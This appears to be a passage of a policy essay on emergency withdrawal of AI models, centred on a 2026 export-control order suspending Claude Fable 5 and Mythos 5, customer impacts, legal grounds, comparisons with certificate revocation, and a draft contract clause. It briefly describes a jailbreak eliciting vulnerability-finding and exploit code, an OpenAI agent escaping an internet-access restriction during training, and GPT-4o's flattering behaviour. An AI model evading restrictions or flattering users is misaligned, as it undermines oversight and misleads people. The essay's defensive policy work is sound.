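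On 12 June, GitHub (2026) added a note to its launch announcement saying that it had suspended Fable 5 "across all GitHub Copilot experiences" and that every other Claude model still worked.

Google's removal of Fable 5 is the least documented. Google Cloud had made the model generally available on 9 June, according to *Claude Fable 5* (Gerstenhaber, 2026). Its release notes list the launch but not the model's removal or return. A customer relying on those notes would have missed both, and outsiders can't tell how long Google took to withdraw the model.

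### What customers' software received

In most of the documented failures, users simply got an error. *Duo* (2026), an incident report from GitLab, which sells tools for writing software, says that people who selected Fable 5 in GitLab's chat assistant got an error, and that error rates stayed high across the services behind the assistant. Users could avoid the error by choosing another model. GitLab then released a fix that removed Fable 5 from its services, which ended the high error rates but still left users to pick a replacement.

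Netlify forwards its customers' requests to several AI companies. It posted a notice about Fable 5 eleven hours after the order, in the middle of the night in the US, and marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off for another two weeks, so a customer whose monitoring relied on such notices might have concluded too early that the model was back.

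The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account, claiming that running sessions failed but new requests silently went to a weaker model. Both accounts could be true of different products, since each application builder decides what its software does when a model becomes unavailable. Errors are more disruptive, but a silent switch is arguably worse for a bank, which could process loan documents for days with a model that nobody had checked for the job.

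In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems, including test systems, for general model names and fallback rules that might still lead to Fable 5. It also advised them to record when they lost access and which model they used instead. It warned that industry rules or promises to clients might require a new review before they switched to Claude Opus 4.8.

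### The legal basis of the order

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two grounds in it:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
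- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets it inform a particular company that specific exports need a licence.

Lawyers call a notice of the second kind an "is informed" letter. The government can issue one quickly because it doesn't have to publish a new rule and wait for comments. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

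Anthropic could have continued to serve foreigners with a licence, but it could hardly have obtained one covering its users in an evening. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the requirement as covering transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Read literally, this seems to include an American using Claude on holiday in France as well as a French engineer in California. Anthropic would have needed to know both where its users were and what passports they held. For business customers, it would have needed to know this about employees it never deals with, whose requests all arrive under their company's key.

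The order was open to challenge. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt, since the model itself stays on the company's servers. Section 744.22 also mainly concerns foreign military-intelligence users, so a court might have questioned how it could support a restriction on all foreigners. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to the Department that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Anthropic complied with the order before arguing against it, which was prudent because the penalties for violating export controls can be severe.

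### Anthropic's case against the order

Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. The government's letter gave no details, and by 12 June Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It argued that if the government recalled models over findings like these, no leading developer could release a new one.

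Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it named, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

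Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. But its claim about rival models is specific enough for the government to have checked, and the government did lift the controls. If the results are right, the Amazon technique gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

Officials still had some reason to be nervous. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A flaw in those safeguards therefore deserves more attention than it would in an ordinary model. Anthropic's testers had found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock many dangerous abilities at once. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in early testing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

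A voluntary withdrawal could rest on equally uncertain evidence. A developer that acts within hours won't have two weeks to compare its model with its competitors', and will sometimes learn afterwards that the withdrawal was unnecessary. The Fable 5 episode suggests that a developer can recover from such a mistake if it can restore the same model.

### Refunds and claims

Anthropic offered refunds to some people who had subscribed to use Fable 5. Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* reports that customers who had upgraded after 9 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by 20 June. But VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report, says the offer covered only plans bought or upgraded between the morning of 9 June and midnight on 14 June, Pacific time.

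The refund process annoyed subscribers, who had to cancel in a browser on a computer or, if they had paid through Apple, ask Apple, according to *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Many who had paid $220 could get only about half of it back. VTC News reports that some American users had received nothing, while customers in the EU did better because European law lets consumers cancel many online purchases within 14 days. These accounts rely heavily on complaints posted online, so they may overstate how often refunds went wrong.

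There seems to be no public record of refunds or credits for businesses. Those that paid per request owed nothing for requests Anthropic didn't answer, but they had to bear the cost of switching models.

Nor does any customer appear to have publicly accused Anthropic of breaking its contract. The one prominent lawsuit was against the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reported on 24 June that Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, was challenging the order. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and wanted a judge to set the order aside, according to Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. (Thubron also writes that Anthropic had by then restored Fable 5 with nationality checks, but this contradicts Anthropic's own timeline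 and is probably wrong.)

Legion filed its complaint even though it could have used Fable 5 for only three days. It argued that AI is advancing so quickly that a firm which falls behind during a suspension can't catch up later. Legion may have exaggerated this to persuade the court, but a firm that had depended on a model for eight months could make the same argument with much better evidence. The government lifted the controls within a week of the report, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

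An American customer with no foreign staff might have had the best claim against Anthropic. The order didn't forbid Anthropic to serve US citizens in the United States, so the illegality clause in its terms didn't obviously apply to such a customer. Anthropic would have replied that it couldn't tell these customers apart from the others in time. That defence would have been good on the first evening but weaker after two weeks, because by then Anthropic could have asked a large bank to certify who was using the model.

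### Bringing the models back

The government restored access to Mythos 5, the less restricted model, first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use it without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. His letter covered named organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff.

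The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, which helps explain this order of events even if Mythos 5 is the more dangerous of the two. In an emergency, a developer that knows its customers well could similarly cut off everyone at first and then readmit those with a good reason to have the model. This would work better for banks and hospitals than for people who had signed up with just an email address.

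Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so a customer who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days got back a service that behaved somewhat differently.

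Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable 5 would return the next day on its own services and that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow "as quickly as possible". AWS followed very quickly. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, records a successful request at 2:50 am US Eastern time on 1 July (3:50 pm in Japan).

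The return was less uniform than the removal. Requests sent through AWS's American routing worked, but those sent through its global routing failed, and a newer type of Bedrock endpoint returned a message that the model did not exist. However, Bedrock now listed Fable 5 in five regions, up from two in June. Restoring a model takes more work than blocking it, because AWS has to get every route working again, whereas customers are supposed to get errors during a withdrawal.

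Anthropic also proposed scoring jailbreaks to decide how urgently to treat them. The score would reflect how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that criminals are already using to devastate power grids, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms their severity. It doesn't say that these mitigations would include withdrawing the model.

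### Other quick removals

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a good example of a developer choosing to withdraw a model quickly. OpenAI finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on 25 April. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote, including bad or harmful ideas. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began returning users to the previous version. It said the rollback took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

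OpenAI took a weekend to decide to roll back its GPT-4o update and a day to do it, on a service it controlled completely. Anthropic and AWS, acting under orders, took four hours to block a model, which is simpler than moving hundreds of millions of people to a different version. ChatGPT's users kept GPT-4o and returned to the version they had used before the update, so they had little reason to complain about the rollback.

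Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, at the end of October 2025. A day or so earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had written to the company to complain that Gemma had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from the public. Developers could still use the model through Google's API, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running them. In November 2022, Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, within three days of launch, but researchers could still get the model. Both companies removed the page where their model was attracting criticism and left the model available elsewhere, which would not prevent harm that comes from the model's abilities.

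In September 2026, OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models, along with other training and evaluation, after an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access. Customers don't appear to have lost access to any released model. The pause seems to have mainly affected OpenAI's internal work, so the company could impose it without asking a cloud partner or breaking a promise to a customer.

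### Cutting off a single customer

Developers have also cut off individual companies for commercial reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to Claude it had given Windsurf, which makes programming tools. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

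Five days is much less than the 30 days' notice Anthropic must give under its standard terms to end an agreement without cause. Anthropic may have reduced Windsurf's capacity without ending the agreement, or the two companies may have negotiated different terms. Windsurf could still buy some access to Claude from other providers. That made the cut-off less disruptive, but it would also have defeated any attempt to keep a dangerous model away from Windsurf.

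OpenAI gave Cursor, another programming tool, much longer. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying it with models and proposed 12 November, 76 days later, as the last day. Nobody was in danger, so OpenAI could give Cursor's users time to prepare.

| Case | Trigger | Notice | Time to removal | Platforms | Legal ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
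| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government order | None | About 4 hours, going by the AWS notice | All | Export controls |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Excessive flattery | None | 3 days to begin, about 24 hours to finish | ChatGPT | Developer's choice; no clause cited |
| Gemma, October 2025 | A senator's complaint | None | A day or so after the complaint | AI Studio only | Developer's choice; no clause cited |
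| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | An agent's escape from a restriction | Not needed | Unclear | Apparently internal | Not needed |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Reported sale to a competitor | Less than 5 days | Less than 5 days | Anthropic's direct service | Unclear |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Sale to SpaceX | 76 days | 76 days, as proposed | OpenAI's supply to Cursor | Unclear |

### A three-day-old model and a binding order

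Few companies can have depended on Fable 5 by 12 June. GitHub was rolling it out gradually, and business customers' administrators had to switch it on. According to InfoQ, Microsoft had already removed it from its own employees' Copilot menu because Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. A bank that needs weeks to check a model would not have finished, and software that had run on Opus 4.8 the week before could switch back.

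Over eight months, the customers in the test case have had time to rewrite their instructions for the model, train staff to use it and lose familiarity with the old system. We can't infer from the Fable 5 episode how long it would take to withdraw a model from them or how they would react.

The order also made the decision for Anthropic. The four hours cover only the time it took to carry out the order. A voluntary withdrawal would first involve steps such as checking the test results, arguing about filters, and getting the chief executive and the lawyers to agree, which could easily take longer than the shutdown itself. Anthropic could also tell customers that it disagreed with the government and was trying to restore access, so they could blame the government instead of Anthropic.

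No publicly known case fills this gap. Developers may have had little need for such a withdrawal so far, because they can usually add a filter to a worrying model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or wait for its routine retirement. They may also have changed models without announcing it or changing the name, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

The closest example of a company withdrawing a model for safety reasons is probably OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. But OpenAI kept selling the model through its API, which would make no sense if it considered the model too dangerous to sell.

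## Writing an emergency withdrawal right into contracts

A developer could prevent most of the disputes in the test case by putting an emergency withdrawal clause in its customer contracts. Such a clause would not be very new, since OpenAI's deprecation policy already has a safety exception and its contract has a detailed procedure for likely infringement claims. It would be difficult to write a clause broad enough to cover a dangerous model that no customer has misused, but narrow enough that a bank will sign it.

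### Proposals since 2023

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) contains an early detailed proposal. It assumes that tests before release will miss some dangers, so developers need a range of responses, from blocking individual users to pulling the model from the market. Contracts would allow these responses and require customers in critical fields to keep a fallback. They would also exempt emergencies from uptime promises, because a developer in breach may bring a dangerous model back too early. Partners that hold the weights would have to follow the developer's decision.

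O'Brien and colleagues did not draft the clause and left open which common contract terms would obstruct it. Judging by developers' and cloud providers' published terms, the main obstacles are notice periods, order forms that name a model, and suspension rights that depend on the customer's conduct.

Later work deals more with operations than with contracts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for tested response plans for each kind of company in the supply chain, and for tools that return users to a version known to be safe. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends checking that response plans include the details needed to reach downstream companies. *AI Debris* (2026) comes closest to proposing contract terms. It would put a withdrawal procedure into procurement contracts, including a review of the incident and a named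 party responsible for any remaining risk.

### How web certificates handle the problem

Website certificates are the closest comparison, because suppliers must sometimes withdraw them within hours and customers must agree to this in advance. A certificate is a small file, issued by a company called a certificate authority, that helps a browser check that it has reached the real website. If an authority breaks the rules, browser makers can stop trusting its certificates, which could ruin its business.

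The CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules. Authorities once had 24 hours to revoke a certificate for any of 15 problems, until CA/Browser Forum (2018) relaxed the deadline for cases without an immediate threat. *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, a section of those rules, gives an authority up to five days if a customer has misused a certificate or broken its agreement, but only 24 hours if the authority can no longer rely on its check that the customer controls the website's domain. The 24-hour deadline can therefore apply to a customer who has done nothing wrong, whereas AI developers have their clearest suspension rights against customers who misbehave.

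Each customer must also acknowledge that the authority may revoke a certificate "immediately" if the rules require it, according to *issuance to subscribers who cannot tolerate prompt revocation*, a post on an industry mailing list.

DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, had to use this right in July 2024. It had omitted an underscore from a code that some customers used to prove control of their domains, so an impostor might have been able to obtain a certificate. On 29 July it told customers that it would revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. There were 83,267 of them, according to the company's public incident report (Rowley, 2024).

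Alegeus, which runs a payment platform for healthcare benefits, sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract. About 20 hours after DigiCert's notice, the court granted a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until a judge can consider the case properly. The order allowed a delay of up to seven days, according to heise's *DigiCert*.

Alegeus had promised its own clients much longer notice of such changes, as *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) explains. Its master agreement with DigiCert also had an "entire agreement" clause but no relevant terms on revocation. DigiCert later confirmed that Alegeus had accepted separate terms that allowed revocation. But Alegeus had not given the court all the contract documents, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), slides from an industry meeting.

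Less than an hour after the order, DigiCert decided to allow delays of up to five days. It had already discussed the risk to critical infrastructure with browser makers, so the order was not the only reason. It first planned to allow delays only in exceptional circumstances, but so many customers claimed to qualify that it could not check them all. It extended the deadline to 3 August for everyone who still needed time, and revoked the last of the 83,267 certificates that day. By then, it had resolved the dispute with Alegeus.

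A court can therefore block a safety measure within a day, even when the supplier has a contractual right to take it. The danger of a model that could help somebody make a weapon is easier to explain to a judge than the danger of a missing underscore. But if the developer had tested its model badly, the customer could say that the developer had caused the emergency, which was also DigiCert's weakness.

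The industry responded with stricter rules for contracts and planning. Mozilla's policy (2025), in effect from March 2025, requires certificate authorities to bind customers by contract to cooperate with revocation deadlines. The authorities must also test their plans for mass revocations and have outsiders assess them. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) followed with its own ballot on mass revocation planning.

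The comparison with certificates is limited because a new certificate does the same job as the old one, while a replacement model behaves differently and may need weeks of checking. An emergency clause for models therefore needs to cover substitutes and money in more detail.

A contract can copy two ideas from American product-safety law, even though an AI model sold to a bank is probably not a consumer product. First, when the Consumer Product Safety Commission orders a recall of a hazardous consumer product, the remedy is normally repair, replacement or a refund. Second, the Commission has a fast-track programme for companies that report a problem and start a recall within 20 working days. In these cases its staff make no preliminary finding that the product is hazardous, which gives companies one less reason to delay.

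### A draft clause

The following draft is a starting point for lawyers:

1. The Provider may suspend a Model if its safety officer certifies in writing that the Model creates a credible risk of mass casualties or serious damage to computer systems, and that no narrower measure would reduce the risk enough in time. The risk need not come from the Customer's use.
2. The Provider will suspend only the versions, capabilities and regions that the risk requires, and will apply the same limits to its own products.
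3. The Provider will give as much notice as the risk allows. Within 24 hours it will explain the reason in general terms and disclose whether a government asked for the suspension.
4. The Provider will offer a suitable substitute, if it has one, at no higher price. The Customer may refuse it.
5. The Provider will refund fees for capacity the Customer cannot use and reduce any minimum commitment by the same amount. After 30 days, the Customer may cancel its commitment to the Model without charge.
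6. An outside evaluator named in this contract will examine the evidence and decide within 72 hours whether the certificate was reasonable. If it was, the Provider owes only what item 5 requires. If it was not, the Customer may claim its direct losses, up to the contract's usual cap.
7. The Provider will restore the Model when the evaluator agrees that the risk is acceptable. After 90 days, it may retire the Model instead.
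8. Anyone who hosts or resells the Model must stop serving it within six hours of receiving the certificate, and must put matching terms in its own customer contracts.
9. This clause prevails over any order form, notice period or service level. A suspension is not an admission of fault.

The trigger for withdrawal specifies the harm rather than citing the developer's safety framework, because the developer can rewrite its framework after the customer has signed. The trigger also covers danger to third parties, which Anthropic's suspension clause doesn't clearly cover, and it applies however the customer uses the model, whereas OpenAI's clause depends on the customer's use.

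The safety officer can act alone because an outside evaluator may need days to understand the results. O'Brien and colleagues suggest considering giving this authority to even more people, as on Toyota's production line, where any operator can call a halt. In one of their hypothetical cases, a security team leader shuts a model down while the chief executive is asleep. A developer that wanted to act this quickly would have to name deputies in the clause.

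The evaluator decides who pays but can't order the developer to switch the model back on during a dispute, because a mistaken order could contribute to a disaster, which is worse than prolonging an interruption.

The draft has no minimum notice period because a public warning would also alert malicious users that they have little time left. O'Brien and colleagues would contact safety-critical customers first, then other businesses, and might reach individual subscribers only by email and a posted announcement. One critic of DigiCert argued that it should have revoked the certificates before telling anybody, which would have left Alegeus no time to go to court. Withdrawing a model without notice might work legally, but it would be a terrible way to treat customers such as hospitals.

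The wording of item 2 depends on how the contract defines "Model". National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) advises customers to define this term precisely, including versions and updates. A precise definition also helps the developer, who may want to suspend one version in an emergency or remove only the model's ability to use outside tools.

O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for returning a model to service and, ideally, testing by outsiders, since a repair can introduce new faults. The repaired model may also behave differently, as Fable 5 did with its new classifier. A bank might reasonably ask for two weeks to check the model before charges for reserved capacity resume.

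### The test case under the draft

Suppose the model gives good advice on growing pathogens. That creates a risk of mass casualties, so the safety officer can certify the risk if the filters have failed. The bank could still argue that letting trusted customers keep the model would be a narrower measure. That argument is fairly strong, because the bank is known to the developer and uses the model harmlessly, though criminals could steal the bank's access keys.

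If the model instead attacks outside computers during ordinary work, trusting the customer doesn't help. But if the developer can switch off the model's tools and still leave it able to summarise documents, item 2 requires the developer to do that.

If the developer withdraws the whole model for 18 days and the evaluator finds the certificate reasonable, the bank gets back the $324,000 it paid for capacity it could not use. That leaves about $7.7 million of its $8 million loss uncovered, so the clause does not replace insurance or a fallback. If the evaluator finds the certificate unreasonable, the bank can also claim the $2 million it spent on temporary staff and engineers, but not its lost profits. An EU bank would still need a transition period under DORA.

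On Bedrock and Azure, item 8 gives the cloud company six hours. AWS withdrew Fable 5 within an evening, so the deadline looks achievable. The item binds AWS only if it appears in AWS's own agreement with the developer, and AWS needs the same right in its contract with the bank. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the certificate rules likewise "are to be flowed down" from one authority to the next.

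The software firm that sells a tool to insurers has the same problem at the end of the supply chain. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* reports that companies building agents on other developers' models often say that they can't negotiate the upstream terms and that they learn of changes at the same time as everyone else. A firm that promises an insurer 60 days' notice when its supplier promises none is making the same mistake as Alegeus.

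Item 8 would not work for the defence agency, because the developer can't reach the isolated network and the Pentagon objects to suppliers having an off-switch. A government version could require the developer to send the certificate and the evidence to a named official, who would have 24 hours to decide whether to stop, restrict or continue using the model and to record the reasons. For hosted models, the contract would also have to exempt certified suspensions from any duty to keep performing during a dispute.

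### Preparing before the emergency

A developer has to be able to find its customers to warn them. DigiCert took about 20 hours from its first incident report to notify customers, partly because the team with access to the data wasn't readily available. Finding customers would be harder for a model sold through several clouds. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping records of who can reach the model, by what route, and where it runs. The records should also identify the customers whose failure could injure someone.

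Customers may miss or ignore an emergency notice even when the developer knows how to contact them. Some DigiCert customers mistook its email for phishing, and others said it never arrived. A developer could agree on a second channel with customers in advance, and publish notices of emergency suspensions in a form that their software can read. A government agency can also publicize the problem. On 30 July 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's alert *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) warned of possible disruption to websites and services.

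Rehearsals would expose such problems earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's framework, in which the chipmaker and model developer describes regular safety drills and says it may discontinue a model if significant misuse risks emerge. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented emergency, is cheap and doesn't interrupt anyone's service, but it can't show whether the bank's software will keep working without the model.

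A live test needs the customer's permission. In *MRSP 3.0*, a mailing-list discussion about revising Mozilla's policy, one certificate authority objected that its contracts didn't allow it to revoke working certificates just for practice. An emergency clause for models could therefore allow one announced interruption a year, perhaps for an hour at night.

The customer has to prepare its own fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or people. Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, advises companies to have a "plan B" before a tool becomes deeply embedded in their business. The bank could test a second model on a sample of loan documents every few months and save the instructions that work. That model should come from a different training run, so that it is less likely to be dangerous in the same way. *Evidence-Governed Adoption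 of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends similar preparation for agents that update themselves, including a record of earlier settings and tool versions. It also warns that some actions can't be reversed. Switching models won't undo the bank's earlier loan refusals.

### Objections to a broad right

A supplier with a broad emergency right could use it to punish a customer or favour its own products. DigiCert, itself a certificate authority, opposed letting authorities revoke certificates without a reason, because some had tried to use revocation to keep customers. AI developers also have commercial reasons to cut customers off. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI's planned cut-off of Cursor concerned who owned Cursor, not how it used the models.

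The draft would not have covered that decision, because it requires the danger to come from the model and the developer to apply the same limits to its own products. Exemptions for trusted customers are a weak point, since a developer could use them to favor its friends over its rivals. The evaluator should therefore see the list of exemptions and the reasons for them. But the clause can't prevent a developer from using a contract's other terms to end it for commercial reasons.

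Banks and hospitals might also refuse to depend on a model that could disappear in an afternoon. Mondaq's *AI In Commercial Contracts* describes the wider conflict between suppliers, who want to be free to change their models, and customers, who need stable versions. But any model a developer hosts can already disappear that quickly, as Fable 5's customers found. The clause makes that risk explicit and adds a refund, which most current contracts lack. A hospital that still can't accept the risk without a working fallback probably shouldn't use the model for critical work.

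The competitive problem is more serious, because a customer may prefer a rival that promises never to withdraw a model suddenly. Certificate authorities avoid this problem because they must all follow the same revocation rules. A common standard would solve it for AI developers too. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that developers pool some of their losses from withdrawals, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, with rules against free riders.

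Governments could abuse the right too. An official who can't lawfully order a withdrawal might call the developer and press it to certify a danger. This is plausible, given that Google removed Gemma from AI Studio about a day after a senator complained. Under the draft, the developer would have to disclose the request and convince the evaluator that the danger was real. Officials could also pressure evaluators, particularly those that depend on government contracts. If officials have good grounds, they should issue an order that customers can challenge in court, as Legion did over Fable 5.

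A fuller review some weeks later could look for pretexts that the evaluator missed in the first 72 hours. But employees will hesitate to speak openly if customers can use their words in a lawsuit. *AI Debris* makes a similar point about aviation, where incident reporting works because the law protects it from some liability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends blameless reviews for the same reason. The reviewer could see all the evidence and give customers only the findings, though a bank that had lost millions would want more than the findings.

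The evaluator's independence is the weakest part of the draft. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, an evaluator who wants more work has a reason to approve every certificate. Customers could instead choose from a list maintained by an industry body, with the developer paying a fixed fee whatever the result. Before any emergency, the evaluators would have to sign confidentiality agreements and learn how to test the model, since 72 hours is too short to do both and evaluate it.
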